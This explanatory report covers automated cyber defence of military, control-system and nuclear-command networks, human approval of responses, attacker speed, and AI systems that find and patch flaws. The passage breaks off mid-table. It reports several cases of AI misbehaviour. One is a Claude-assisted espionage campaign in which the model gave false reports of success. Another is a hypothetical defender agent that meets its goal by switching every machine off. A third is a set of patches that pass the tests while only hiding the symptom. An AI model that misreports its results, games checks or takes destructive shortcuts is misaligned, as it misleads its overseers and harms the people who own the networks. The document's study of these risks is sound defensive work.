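# Automated cyber defence of military and nuclear-command networks

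## What is being defended, and what does it mean to automate the defence?

Automated cyber defence is the use of software to protect computer networks with little or no human help. The software's tasks are to find and repair flaws through which an attacker could enter, detect intruders, limit the damage and restore what the intruders broke. Armed forces have good reason to want it, because their networks are very large, hostile states attack them, and specialists who can defend them are scarce. They also have reason to be careful, because some of these networks are safety-critical, meaning that a failure or wrong behaviour can kill people or disable a vital military function. Most of the public evidence comes from the United States and Britain, and much of it from officials describing their own programmes.

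### Three kinds of network

Much military computing resembles that of any large company. The US Department of War's *Zero Trust for Operational Technology* lists such office systems, including email, document sharing, purchasing, equipment inventories and the service that checks a soldier's identity card at log-in. (The Department of Defense adopted "Department of War" as a second name in September 2025.) Many of these systems run on the US military's global information network, which older sources call DODIN and some 2026 sources call DoWIN. An intruder in these systems can read plans, steal personal data or falsify supply records, but an hour's outage is usually just a nuisance.

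Control systems, by contrast, operate physical equipment. Engineers call them operational technology. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, defines the term to include all programmable devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. The basic unit is the control loop. A sensor measures, say, the pressure in a ship's cooling line and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares it with the desired value and computes a correction, which an actuator such as a valve or a motor carries out. The loop then repeats, after an interval that may be a few milliseconds or several minutes. Loops like this run the engines and cooling of ships and vehicles, and the power and water supply of bases.

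The Department of War divides a control system into an upper layer of operator workstations, servers and firewalls, which resembles an office network, and a lower layer of controllers, sensors, valves and safety devices. Its guidance covers the electrical supply that feeds a weapon system but leaves the targeting and firing systems to separate rules. British ambitions include more of the fighting equipment. Dstl, the government's defence laboratory, aims for "self-defending, self-recovering concepts for military platforms", meaning ships, aircraft and vehicles, in its tender *Python Developers to Support the Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD) Project* (2021).

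Control systems used to be hard to reach because they were isolated and ran on specialised hardware. According to NIST, low-cost standard networking has replaced much of that and brought the weaknesses of office computers with it. Many military control systems still have no permanent outside connection. The Department of War believes this gives a false sense of security, because technicians plug in laptops, bring in data on removable media and install new software, and insiders already have access. The US cyber security agency CISA reports that groups like Volt Typhoon, which the US government links to the Chinese state, have targeted control systems to maintain access to them.

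Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, comprises the people, procedures and systems through which leaders receive warning, decide, and direct nuclear forces. Philip Reiner, who heads the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, complained in a talk, Reiner, in *AI's Implications for Nuclear Weapons Systems*, that conversations about NC3 tend to be about launching weapons and nothing else. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, set out the five functions that the Pentagon assigns to it:

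- **Situation monitoring** is the collection and assessment of information about friendly and hostile forces, from sensors, field commanders, intelligence and open sources.
- **Planning** means preparing and revising plans for the use of nuclear and other forces.
- **Decision-making** covers the review and consultation that take place when leaders consider using or moving nuclear weapons.
- **Force direction** puts the decision into effect, whether that is to execute, to terminate or to disable weapons, and guards against unauthorised use.
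- **Force management** is the assignment, training, deployment and maintenance that keep the forces ready to act on an order.

The hardware of a nuclear-command network includes satellites that detect the heat of a missile launch within minutes, radars that then track the missile, command posts on the ground and in aircraft, and the land lines, undersea cables, radios and satellite links between them. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) put the number of component systems in the American network at 204, and the *Defense Primer* (2026) that replaced it put the number at 250. Both attributed the count to unnamed others, so "more than 200", the phrase in Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, is about as exact as the public evidence supports. Not every country's system resembles the American one. Saltini and colleagues describe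 Russia's as similarly vast and old, China's as simpler and free of Cold War hardware, and those of India and Pakistan as more centralised.

NC3 overlaps with other systems and depends on them. American services and commands added to it piece by piece over decades, and most of its systems carry both nuclear and conventional military traffic. A command post also needs electricity and cooling, which control systems manage. An intruder can therefore affect NC3 without entering a nuclear network.

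### Flaws, and the defender's cycle

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, hardware or configuration that an attacker can use to make a system do what its owner does not want. An exploit is a program or sequence of inputs that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers know of before the software's maker has a patch, so called because the defenders have had zero days to prepare.

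Defenders work in a cycle of finding flaws, repairing them, detecting intruders, containing them and recovering. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023), a joint study by a British and an American research centre, sorts this work under the headings of NIST's cybersecurity framework: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover.

Suppose an air base runs a logistics network to track fuel, spare parts and deliveries. Contractors file their delivery notes through a web page, and the program behind it has a vulnerability that lets it accept uploaded files without checking their type and run any file that somebody requests by name. An overnight scan of the base's software lists several hundred possible flaws, including this one. A person decides which are real and which are urgent, and ranks this one low. When its turn comes, the maker supplies a patch and a test team tries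 it on a copy of the system. An officer then decides to take the page down for the change the following weekend, but on the Wednesday before, an intruder uploads a file that gives him control of the web server.

An intruder finds a supply clerk's stored password and, at two in the morning, uses it to log in to one machine after another. Monitoring software compares these logins with the clerk's usual activity and raises an alarm. An analyst then has to decide whether it is an attack or a false positive, an alarm raised by harmless activity such as the clerk working late before an exercise.

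The analyst judges that it is an attack and now needs a containment action, a step that limits an attack in progress. Disabling the clerk's account would disrupt little. But the intruder has just connected to the fuel database, and isolating that machine would stop the base from issuing fuel to aircraft due to leave at five. The analyst may not decide this alone, so he wakes the officer responsible for the network, who telephones the officer responsible for flying. By the time they agree, the intruder has had most of an hour to act.

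Recovery takes days. Technicians rebuild the server from a clean copy, replace the passwords and check the fuel records against paper. Someone with authority decides that the network is fit to reconnect. The team finally installs the patch and searches the base's other programs for the same mistake, which restarts the cycle.

### Rules, learning and autonomy

Software did much of the work in that story by scanning, comparing and raising the alarm, but people made the decisions. "Automating the defence" can mean giving software more of the work or letting it make some of the decisions, and the two raise very different questions.

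The oldest form of automated defence is the fixed rule. An administrator might set the system to lock any account after ten wrong passwords. Such a rule is easy to predict and test, but it cannot respond to anything the administrator did not foresee. An attacker can also exploit it, locking every account on the base by entering ten wrong passwords for each.

Machine learning replaces the rule a person writes with one that a program derives from examples. Developers give the program many past log-ins, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its output fits those examples. In a large model, nobody can simply read the resulting rule from those numbers. The trained program usually outputs an estimate, such as a 0.93 probability that a log-in is hostile. Somebody must still choose the confidence threshold, the estimated probability of an attack above which the system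 may act.

Autonomy concerns who chooses an action and who releases it, regardless of whether a person wrote the program's rule or the program learned it. A learned detector may only be able to show an alert on a screen, while the crude password rule acts at once and on its own.

Definitions differ on how much choice a system needs before it counts as autonomous. The Dutch research organisation TNO (2023) requires only that the system perform certain security tasks without real-time interaction with an operator, so the password lock would qualify. CSET's *Autonomous Cyber Defense*, the American edition of the study by Lohn and colleagues, requires the system to "independently compose and implement safe, proportionate and effective courses of action". A machine can work entirely alone and still not meet this stricter definition. In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest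 in which computers attacked and defended one another with no human help. Lohn and colleagues call the entrants not particularly autonomous, because people had prescribed most of their techniques. The stricter definition is more useful for military purposes because it marks the point at which a machine may do something that nobody had in mind when they switched it on.

Engineers often build such a system around a loop of four steps, which TNO (2025) gives as monitor, analyse, plan and execute, all drawing on a shared store of knowledge. At the air base, a program would monitor the log-ins, analyse them as a probable theft of the clerk's password, plan a response by comparing the likely effects of disabling the account and isolating the database, and execute one of the two. Research has concentrated on the first half of the loop. In their literature review, Lohn and colleagues found five times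 as many applications to detection as to response. But detection protects a network only if a person or program acts on it. On the eve of the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russia released HermeticWiper, a program that deletes the software a computer needs to start up. Engineers had analysed it and published its signature within hours, but it was still disabling Ukrainian computers at least a month later.

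A person can stay involved in the response in two ways. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it happens. For example, the software might propose isolating a fuel database, then wait for approval. With a human on the loop, the software acts while a person watches and can stop or reverse its actions. It might isolate the database without waiting, and the officer on watch could reconnect it.

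Lohn and colleagues point out that a defender program loses its speed advantage if it must wait for approval at every step. They add that human defenders are also rarely free to act as they choose, and that some actions, such as stopping a service or permanently wiping a user's computer, are risky whether a person or a program takes them. A human on the loop is a safeguard only if that person understands what is happening in time and can still undo the action. The officer can reconnect a database with one command, but she cannot restore a wiped disk without a copy or reverse an aircraft's missed take-off.

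In nuclear policy, "human in the loop" is used more narrowly. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2022 US commitment to keep a person in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. The commitment was meant to cover the use of weapons and proposals to use AI in NC3. It does not specify whether a program that disconnects a suspect server on a warning network takes an action "critical to informing" that decision.

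### When the defence does the damage

On an office network, a defender who is unsure whether a connection is hostile can usually cut it. The owner cares most about confidentiality (keeping unauthorised people from reading the data) and integrity (keeping them from altering it), and can tolerate losing the service for a while to protect either.

Control systems have a different order of priorities. NIST puts human safety first and protection of the physical process second, and states that "any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." It also warns that even a momentary stop may be unacceptable, and operators often have to schedule outages days or weeks ahead. A correction that reaches a valve late, or at irregular intervals, can be as bad as no correction. The equipment has to behave predictably, so a defensive tool that slows it down or makes it behave unexpectedly does some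 of the damage an attacker would.

Even ordinary security measures can disrupt control systems. A ping sweep, in which a program sends a short message to every address on a network to see which machines answer, has set idle machinery moving. Many control computers run the exact version of an old operating system that their equipment needs, and the Department of War notes that their owners exclude them from the normal patching, scanning and anti-virus services because an update may break them.

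Cutting a connection to keep an intruder out can cause failures well beyond the network being defended. NIST describes how the loss of one microwave link in an electricity network could leave operators unable to monitor it, force a large generator off line and end in a blackout that also stops water treatment and fuel pipelines. NIST's example covers any disruption of the link, so a defender who cut it deliberately could set off the same chain of failures.

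A further hazard is that a program left to find its own way to a goal may choose one its designers did not intend. Lohn and colleagues give the example of a defender agent, a program that observes a network and chooses containment or recovery actions. If its only goal is to keep malicious software off every machine, it can succeed by switching all the machines off. Their example concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. A badly written instruction to a person could go wrong in the same way, but the person would probably ask what was meant.

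Control engineers do not object to automation itself. NIST acknowledges that people cannot always react quickly or consistently enough to run a physical process, and a fuse cuts the current without human approval. Engineers trust the fuse because they know what will blow it and what will happen when it blows. They can predict much less about a learned program that selects among dozens of responses, even if it performs better on average.

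Control systems usually put availability ahead of integrity, but in NC3 integrity matters just as much. The system has to work during and after a nuclear attack, yet a forged order or a false warning could be as disastrous as a failure to communicate. Cortino and Murphy describe the requirement as "always/never": an order from the president must always get through, and no weapon may ever be launched without one or by accident. An automatic filter that blocks suspicious messages helps meet the "never" requirement, but it violates the "always" requirement if it blocks a genuine order.

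## Do attacks now move too fast for people to approve each response?

The intruder at the air base gained most of an hour while an analyst looked for someone with the authority to isolate a database. US Army leaders now argue that defenders will not have that long. They fear that a single attack may finish before anyone has approved a response, and that many attacks at once may overwhelm the people who must approve the responses.

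### The Army's exercise

On 27 April 2026 the US Army brought executives from 14 technology companies to the Pentagon for AI TTX 2.0, a half-day tabletop exercise in which participants discussed an imagined crisis without touching a real network. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) names twelve of the firms, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the other two asked to stay anonymous. The scenario was set in 2027, when a crisis in the Indo-Pacific had grown into a cyber war against US military networks. The enemy used AI to launch "salvo after salvo of attacks", according to Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's principal cyber adviser, in Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*. The attacks kept adapting to the Army's defences, arguably faster than a human defender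 could follow.

Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, told reporters afterwards that AI tools can find and attack flaws faster than people can close them, so telling somebody to "patch faster" is "just unrealistic". He wanted to know where AI might defend a network on its own, and his staff began work on a "risk continuum" to decide when to allow it. Pugh thought the Army already used AI very well to detect intrusions, but said it lacked software that would also respond to them.

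The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, ran the event as a seminar. Each executive suggested how to handle the conflict, and officers and officials asked questions. The exercise is decent evidence of what senior officers and their suppliers believe, but it is not evidence that attackers are as fast as the one in the scenario, because that speed was a premise. Several of those suppliers sell automated defences, and CrowdStrike and Google also publish yearly figures on how fast attackers move.

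### What automated attackers can do in a test

Better evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take people an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model averaged 16. A newer version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested later finished in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed an attack on a second simulated network, built around industrial control equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had got stuck among that network's ordinary office computers.

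AISI also estimates the length of task that a model can complete four times out of five, measured by how long a human expert would take. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, the length was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute calculated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. Over two years, the slower rate multiplies the length by 8 and the faster one by about 34. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI cannot yet tell whether their results are the start of a new trend or a single jump. The test also has too few hard tasks to measure much further progress. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

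The 16 minutes and the 20 hours are both human working time, and a model may need much more or much less. None of these figures measures how fast a model works. AISI has measured how much of an attack a model can carry out without human direction. This autonomy affects speed indirectly, because the attack doesn't have to pause while an operator reads the results and decides what to try next. It also lets one operator run many attacks at once.

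The test conditions also favoured the attacker. AISI gave the models access to the network at the start, the networks had no active defenders or defensive software, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. The tests therefore cannot show whether an attacker would outpace active defenders. The same doubt remains with a newer model. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security firm Irregular, OpenAI's latest flagship averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for its predecessor, but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. It scored 52% on evading detection, against 51% before, and an attacker that sets off alarms gives defenders more time to respond.

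There is one well-known case of a largely automated campaign against real targets. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to try to spy on about thirty organisations, and had broken into a small number of them. By Anthropic's estimate the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and it sent requests faster than any human team could. Some of its reports of success were false, so the operators had to check its results. People still stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each operation, so the attackers themselves accepted some delay to keep a human in the loop. This account comes from the company whose product was misused, and the targeted organisations have not published accounts that corroborate it.

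### How fast intruders move on real networks

CrowdStrike, which monitors customers' networks, measures "breakout time", the interval between an intruder's first entry and their first move to another machine. For criminal groups in 2025, the average was 29 minutes and the fastest was 27 seconds (CrowdStrike, 2026). In one intrusion, the intruders began copying data out within four minutes.

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reports an even shorter time. Some criminal groups specialise in getting in and then pass their access to a second group that does the damage. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) puts the median time between entry and hand-off at 22 seconds in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022. This mostly reflects how criminals now divide their labour, rather than how long defenders have to respond. The first group installs the second group's tools as it enters,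 and the second group can use them whenever it likes. Such hand-offs appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) found that in espionage cases, by contrast, the intruder had been inside for a median of 122 days before anyone noticed. With one family of hidden access tools, the average was 393 days. Armed forces should worry more about these intruders than about thieves, and forty minutes spent on approval makes no difference against someone who has already had four months.

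War could change that, because a state that has sat quietly in a network for a year can choose the day it starts breaking things, and from then on minutes may count. Russia used HermeticWiper on the eve of an invasion, and Volt Typhoon could use the access it has to control systems in the same way. The commercial figures mostly cover peacetime theft and spying, so they are a poor guide to the pace the Army's scenario assumed.

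Attackers' speed also matters before they get in, in the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use. Here the published numbers seem to contradict one another:

- In the first half of 2026, 88% of the exploitation that CrowdStrike (2026) saw of flaws with a public demonstration came within 48 hours of that demonstration.
- Mandiant estimates the mean time to exploit a flaw at minus seven days, so that on average attackers were using it a week before a patch existed.
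- VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers 495 flaws that the company added to its list of exploited ones in that half-year. Attackers had used 23% of them on or before the day of publication, down from 29% in 2025. For about 61%, the first known use came more than a month after publication.

These companies measure different things. CrowdStrike's percentage is a share of all exploitation, so one widely exploited flaw can affect it heavily, whereas VulnCheck counts each flaw once. Mandiant's figure is a mean, so a few flaws exploited long before their patches were released can make it negative. VulnCheck's median time from publication to known exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 the year before, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*.

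Eubank's remark about patching therefore holds for some flaws but not others. Patching quickly does not help when attackers exploit a flaw before its patch exists. But for most flaws on VulnCheck's list, an owner who patched within a month would have done so before the first known attack.

Sources also disagree about how much of this speed is due to AI. CrowdStrike credits AI with much of the acceleration, as does Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), which claims that AI has cut the time for defence "from months to mere hours", though its data end in October 2025. Mandiant, whose investigators spent over 500,000 hours on incidents that year, does not regard 2025 as a year in which AI directly caused breaches. It blames most of them on ordinary human and organisational failures. By mid-2026, the large number of flaws discovered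 by AI had not led to a large number of attacks. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses AI to search for flaws, had reported more than 23,000 findings, but only 126 had been entered in the public catalogue, and VulnCheck could confirm the exploitation of just one.

### The race

A little arithmetic shows when a person's approval matters. Start the clock when the intruder enters. Let *D* be the time until the defence detects him, *R* the time people take to review the case and approve a response, and *E* the time needed to execute it. Let *A* be the time the attacker needs to reach the next machine. The attack spreads if

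*D* + *R* + *E* > *A*.

Suppose that the air base's monitoring software raises the alarm after 5 minutes, finding and persuading the two officers takes 40, and cutting the connection takes 1. The defence needs 46 minutes and the average criminal needs 29, so the attack spreads before the connection is cut. Without the approval step, the defence needs only 6 minutes and cuts the connection well before the attack can spread. On these numbers, there is a good case for removing human approval.

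Not every intruder moves too fast for people to approve each response. The unhurried intruder and the base's times in this table are invented. The spy breaks out at the criminals' average speed but goes unnoticed for 122 days, a figure from Mandiant.

| Intruder | Time the attacker needs | Defence with approval | Defence without approval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average criminal | 29 minutes | 46 minutes | 6 minutes | Spreads only if approval is required |
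| Fastest criminal | 27 seconds | 46 minutes | 6 minutes | Spreads either way |
| Unnoticed spy | 29 minutes | 122 days and 41 minutes | 122 days and 1 minute | Spreads either way |
| Unhurried intruder | 2 hours | 46 minutes | 6 minutes | Contained either way |

Removing approval changes the result only when *A* is at least *D* + *E* but less than *D* + *R* + *E*, which at this base means the attacker needs between 6 and 46 minutes. The average criminal falls within that range, but the share of intrusions that do can't be worked out from an average and would differ for every network. The base needs quicker detection to stop faster attackers, or internal barriers to slow them down. To stop the spy, it first needs to detect him. Mandiant found that only 52% of the victims it investigated in 2025 first discovered the intrusion themselves, while the rest heard of it from an outsider or the attacker.

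The base can also reduce *R* without removing the person. Most of the forty minutes went on telephone calls. If the base let the analyst on duty isolate the database on his own judgement, and he took 5 minutes over it, the total would be 11 minutes and the average criminal would still be too slow.

The formula leaves out the cost of a false positive, such as aircraft grounded because a clerk worked late.

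### The workload

Even when each review is quick, the number of attacks can overwhelm reviewers. By August, Pugh was describing the exercise's scenario as thousands of simultaneous autonomous attacks, according to AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*. If 1,000 incidents an hour each needed 6 minutes of a person's attention, they would create 6,000 minutes of work every hour, enough to keep 100 reviewers busy at all times. A week has 168 hours and a working week about 40, so each post needs 4.2 people, and the Army would have to employ 420 before allowing for leave or training.

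Even a small shortage of reviewers can cause long delays. If 1,000 incidents arrive each hour and ninety reviewers can clear only 900, the backlog grows by 100 an hour. After ten hours, 1,000 incidents are waiting, and the next one to arrive will wait 67 minutes for review. That wait adds to *R*, so a defence fast enough to stop any single intruder can be too slow when many incidents arrive at once.

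The figure of 1,000 is the weak point in this calculation because it depends on what counts as an incident and who sorts them first. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) gives figures for a very large operation. The company's systems produce more than 14 million leads a day, meaning activity that might need checking. Software and analysts reduce these to about 36,000 customer notifications a year, or four an hour. At 6 minutes each, reviewing every lead would require about 58,000 people on duty at all times, while reviewing only the notifications would take less than one person's time.

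CrowdStrike calls manual review of all 14 million leads unfeasible. The comparison covers many customers and does not show how many attacks the sorting missed, but it does show that a shortage of reviewers is first of all a reason to automate the sorting. A thousand alarms may also come from a single attack, which is why Mandiant advises defenders to connect related events rather than judge each alert alone. If software groups the thousand alarms into 50 cases, five reviewers can keep up. The workload argument for letting machines respond alone becomes strong only if an enemy can produce a thousand separate attacks an hour that remain after sorting and each need a different decision.

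### Where the rest of the time goes

Sceptics can reply that approval is a small part of the delay. Much of it comes from buying tools, accrediting them (getting official permission to run them on a military network) and maintaining old equipment, and removing the need for an officer's approval would not shorten any of that.

The evidence on patching supports them. Verizon's yearly study of breaches found that organisations took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully, up from 32 the year before (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026). They had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that CISA lists as known to be used by attackers, down from 38%. Verizon blames the growing number of flaws, which makes it harder to choose what to fix first. The forty minutes at the air base are less than a thousandth of 43 days. These figures are for organisations in general, though, and come without comparable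 military ones.

CISA has responded by sorting flaws more strictly. In June 2026 it ordered federal civilian agencies to patch the most dangerous ones within three days, according to The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities*. CyberScoop reported that when CISA tried the new criteria on one large agency, 1% of the flaws fell under the three-day limit and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. The order does not bind the armed forces, but it suggests that an organisation can patch its most dangerous flaws much faster while people still make the decisions.

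Army officials name several causes of delay besides approval. Pugh complained of "long acquisition pipelines". The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) reports that the second of the exercise's two problems was the weakness caused by mixed networks, old systems and uneven modernisation. Eubank distinguished human speed and machine speed from "organizational speed", and said that none of the 19 points he wrote down that day was a product. In Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), the commander of a division testing a new command-and-control system said of the older way of doing things that "it would take forever". Security teams there now scan new software continuously as they add it.

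The sceptics' reply is much weaker once an intruder is inside. Faster software procurement won't stop an attack already under way, and if the intruder needs half an hour to spread, forty minutes of telephone calls for approval can give him enough time. Yet the officials who spoke after the exercise didn't say how long approval takes on an Army network, or how often it has let an attack spread. There is better evidence for the other delays: Verizon has measured how long patching takes, and the officials cited procurement and old equipment from experience. The case for giving machines more freedom depends on the harm done by waiting for approval, but so far the evidence for that harm is a scenario and commercial breakout times.

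An automated responder has to go through the same slow channels before it can save any time. After the April exercise, the Army hoped to start trying out promising tools within 30 to 90 days. On 19 August, sixteen weeks later, Pugh said that three lines of work were under way, at varying stages. One of them, Project Griffin, is meant to provide software that responds to attacks together with a human operator, and perhaps one day alone. Pugh told AFCEA's conference that the Army would send its request for proposals to industry in the next day or so.

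## How well can AI find software flaws and write correct patches?

At the air base, an overnight scan listed several hundred possible flaws, and people had to work out which were real and then wait for patches. A cyber reasoning system is software that finds vulnerabilities, proves they are real and writes patches for them, all without human help. The best systems now find flaws quickly and cheaply, but their patches are less dependable because a patch can pass every test and still be wrong.

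### From program to patch

Suppose the base's logistics network runs a program that receives fuel requests from other units. Each request starts with a number giving the length of the unit's name, followed by the name itself. The program sets aside memory for 16 characters, then copies in as many characters as the stated length. Its author forgot to check that this length is no more than 16. If somebody sends a name of 200 characters, the last 184 overwrite whatever the program keeps in the neighbouring memory. An attacker who chooses those characters carefully may be able to take control of the program.

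Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the seven systems that reached the final of a DARPA contest in 2025. In outline, such a system would deal with the fuel program like this:

1. It analyses the code. Conventional tools map which parts of the program call which others, and a language model picks out suspicious places, such as a copy whose size depends on a number sent from outside.
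2. It generates test inputs. A tool called a fuzzer runs the program on enormous numbers of slightly altered requests, and keeps the ones that reach parts of the code no earlier request had reached.
3. It confirms the fault. The system runs a special build of the program that halts as soon as anything writes outside its allotted memory. The 200-character request halts it, and the system saves that request as proof of the vulnerability.
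4. It locates the cause. The crash report names the line where the program stopped, which may be a long way from the mistake, so a language model reads backwards through the code.
5. It writes a candidate patch, here a check on the length.
6. It rebuilds the program. If the patched code does not compile, the system returns to the previous step with the error message.
7. It runs tests. The system sends the 200-character request again to see whether the crash has gone, then runs the project's own tests to see whether ordinary requests still work.

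Fuzzers and language models make up for each other's weaknesses. If a program decompresses its input before reaching a flaw, a fuzzer's random changes nearly always corrupt the compressed data, and the program rejects the input before it reaches the flaw. A language model can read the code, work out the format and write a short script that produces correctly compressed data containing a value meant to trigger the flaw. Six of the seven finalists used models to write starting inputs for their fuzzers, and five also used models to try to trigger flaws directly.

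### How a bad patch passes

If the project's tests contain only short unit names, such as "2 SQN", the system might write any of the three patches in this table.

| Version of the program | 5-character name (in the tests) | 200-character name (the crash) | 20-character name (never tested) | 12-character name (never tested) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | Accepted | Overwrites memory | Overwrites memory | Accepted |
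| Reject names over 64 characters | Accepted | Rejected | Overwrites memory | Accepted |
| Reject names over 8 characters | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected, though valid |
| Reject names over 16 characters | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |

All three patches pass. A limit of 64, perhaps copied from another part of the message, still lets an attacker get in with a 20-character name. A limit of 8 keeps the attacker out but also prevents an allied squadron with a 12-character name from ordering fuel.

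More fuzzing would probably expose the limit of 64, because a 20-character name would halt the special build. It would miss the limit of 8, because the program rejects the request without crashing. Only someone who knows that units with longer names exist could catch that mistake.

Team Atlanta, which won DARPA's contest, acknowledges in *Ensembles of Agents for Robust and Effective Automated Patching* that a team can check that a patch is plausible but cannot fully verify that it is correct. *PATCHEVAL* (2025) compares other ways of judging a patch. Comparing it with the official fix may reject a good patch that solves the problem differently, a second language model acting as judge evaluates only the text and not how the program behaves, and expert review requires available experts. The benchmark therefore runs security tests and ordinary tests that the software's developers wrote. This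 is sensible, but those tests also cover only the cases that the developers thought of.

### DARPA's two contests

Entrants in DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between computers, patched simplified programs on an operating system used for the contest. *ATLANTIS* (2025), Team Atlanta's description of its later system, treats the contest as a proof of concept on a contrived computer architecture. Repairing real software remained much harder. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) cites an evaluation in which the leading repair tools produced a testable patch for about 20% of real flaws. About 44% of those patches worked without breaking anything, so the tools repaired about 9% of the flaws.

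DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran from 2023 to 2025 and used real open-source software. The organisers planted flaws in it, most newly written but modelled on old ones, so that the answers would not be in the language models' training data. Forty-two teams entered. Each of the seven finalists had $85,000 to spend on computing and $50,000 on language models, and the systems ran for about 143 hours in all. Teams could not intervene after deployment, according to *PatchIsland* (2026).

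The table combines the results of all the teams. The figures come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) and from *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the slides that DARPA's programme manager, Carney, showed at the prize-giving. The slides give the number of planted flaws in the final as 70, which DARPA later corrected to 63.

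| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found by at least one system | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched by at least one system | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Average time to a patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |
| Real, previously unreported flaws found | 1 | 18 |

No single system matched the totals in the table. Zhang and colleagues report that the winner submitted 37 distinct patches, of which about 31 were correct. They also count 25 real flaws found and 12 patched, while DARPA counts 18 and 11. The group includes members of three finalist teams and of the contest's organiser, Kudu Dynamics, so it had unusually good access to the data but also a stake in the contest's reputation.

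DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, but Carney counted any single success as a task, such as proving that a flaw existed, patching it or judging a report correctly. His slides give total spending as $359,000, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that at least one system patched. This figure is too high for a single system, because the total covers seven systems working on the same flaws, but it is a better guide than $152 to the cost of repairing a flaw.

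A patch had to remove the flaw and preserve the program's functions. The organisers tested each patch against every team's crash-causing inputs and later checked the patches by hand. A correct patch earned three to six points, depending on how soon the team submitted it, while proof of a flaw earned one or two. The penalty for wrong answers was small, so a team that was right half the time on a challenge lost only 6% of its points there. Theori came third with 32% of its patches correct, and would have come second without the penalty. If half the patches on a safety-critical military network were wrong, the harm would be far greater than the contest's penalty suggests.

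The contest also rewarded reliability more than sophistication. When Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing alone in a laboratory, it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, and one simple patching agent repaired 31. They estimate a system that ran such basic tools reliably would have finished in the top three. The runners-up, Trail of Bits and Theori, both started well but then did worse, probably because building the network-analysis program Wireshark for testing used about a terabyte of disk space. Another system stopped working when its central scheduling computer ran out of memory, and its only output was more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw.

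Language models did improve on fuzzing alone. The systems found 22 planted flaws that the laboratory fuzzing had missed, but 15 of these were in challenges where the organisers had told the systems which code had changed. Searching a few hundred altered lines is useful, especially for a developer about to accept a change, but it is easier than searching decades of old code for a flaw in an unknown place. Seven of the Java flaws went unpatched, including four that made the program loop for ever. A program that hangs produces little of the crash information that the patching systems relied on to find the cause.

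### How many passing patches are correct?

Zhang and colleagues gave the 63 planted flaws, along with the inputs that triggered them, to two agents: MultiRetrieval, a simple one from Team Atlanta, and Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming tool. Two experts then read the patches that had passed every automatic test and judged 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 and 20 of Claude Code's 53 to be wrong.

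Some of the rejected patches hid the symptom, for example by stopping an endless loop after a fixed number of iterations without fixing the cause. Others blocked one way of triggering the flaw but left another open. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of images. A patch to Wireshark used the length stated in the packet instead of the length the program had verified, which is similar to the original mistake in the fuel program.

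Later studies report very different rates of such errors, partly because they count different things. In early 2026, Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* repeated the experiment on the same flaws with newer agents. *Why LLMs Fail* (2026) and *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities*, from the password-manager company 1Password, counted every security patch their models wrote, including those that failed the tests.

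| Source | Patches counted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
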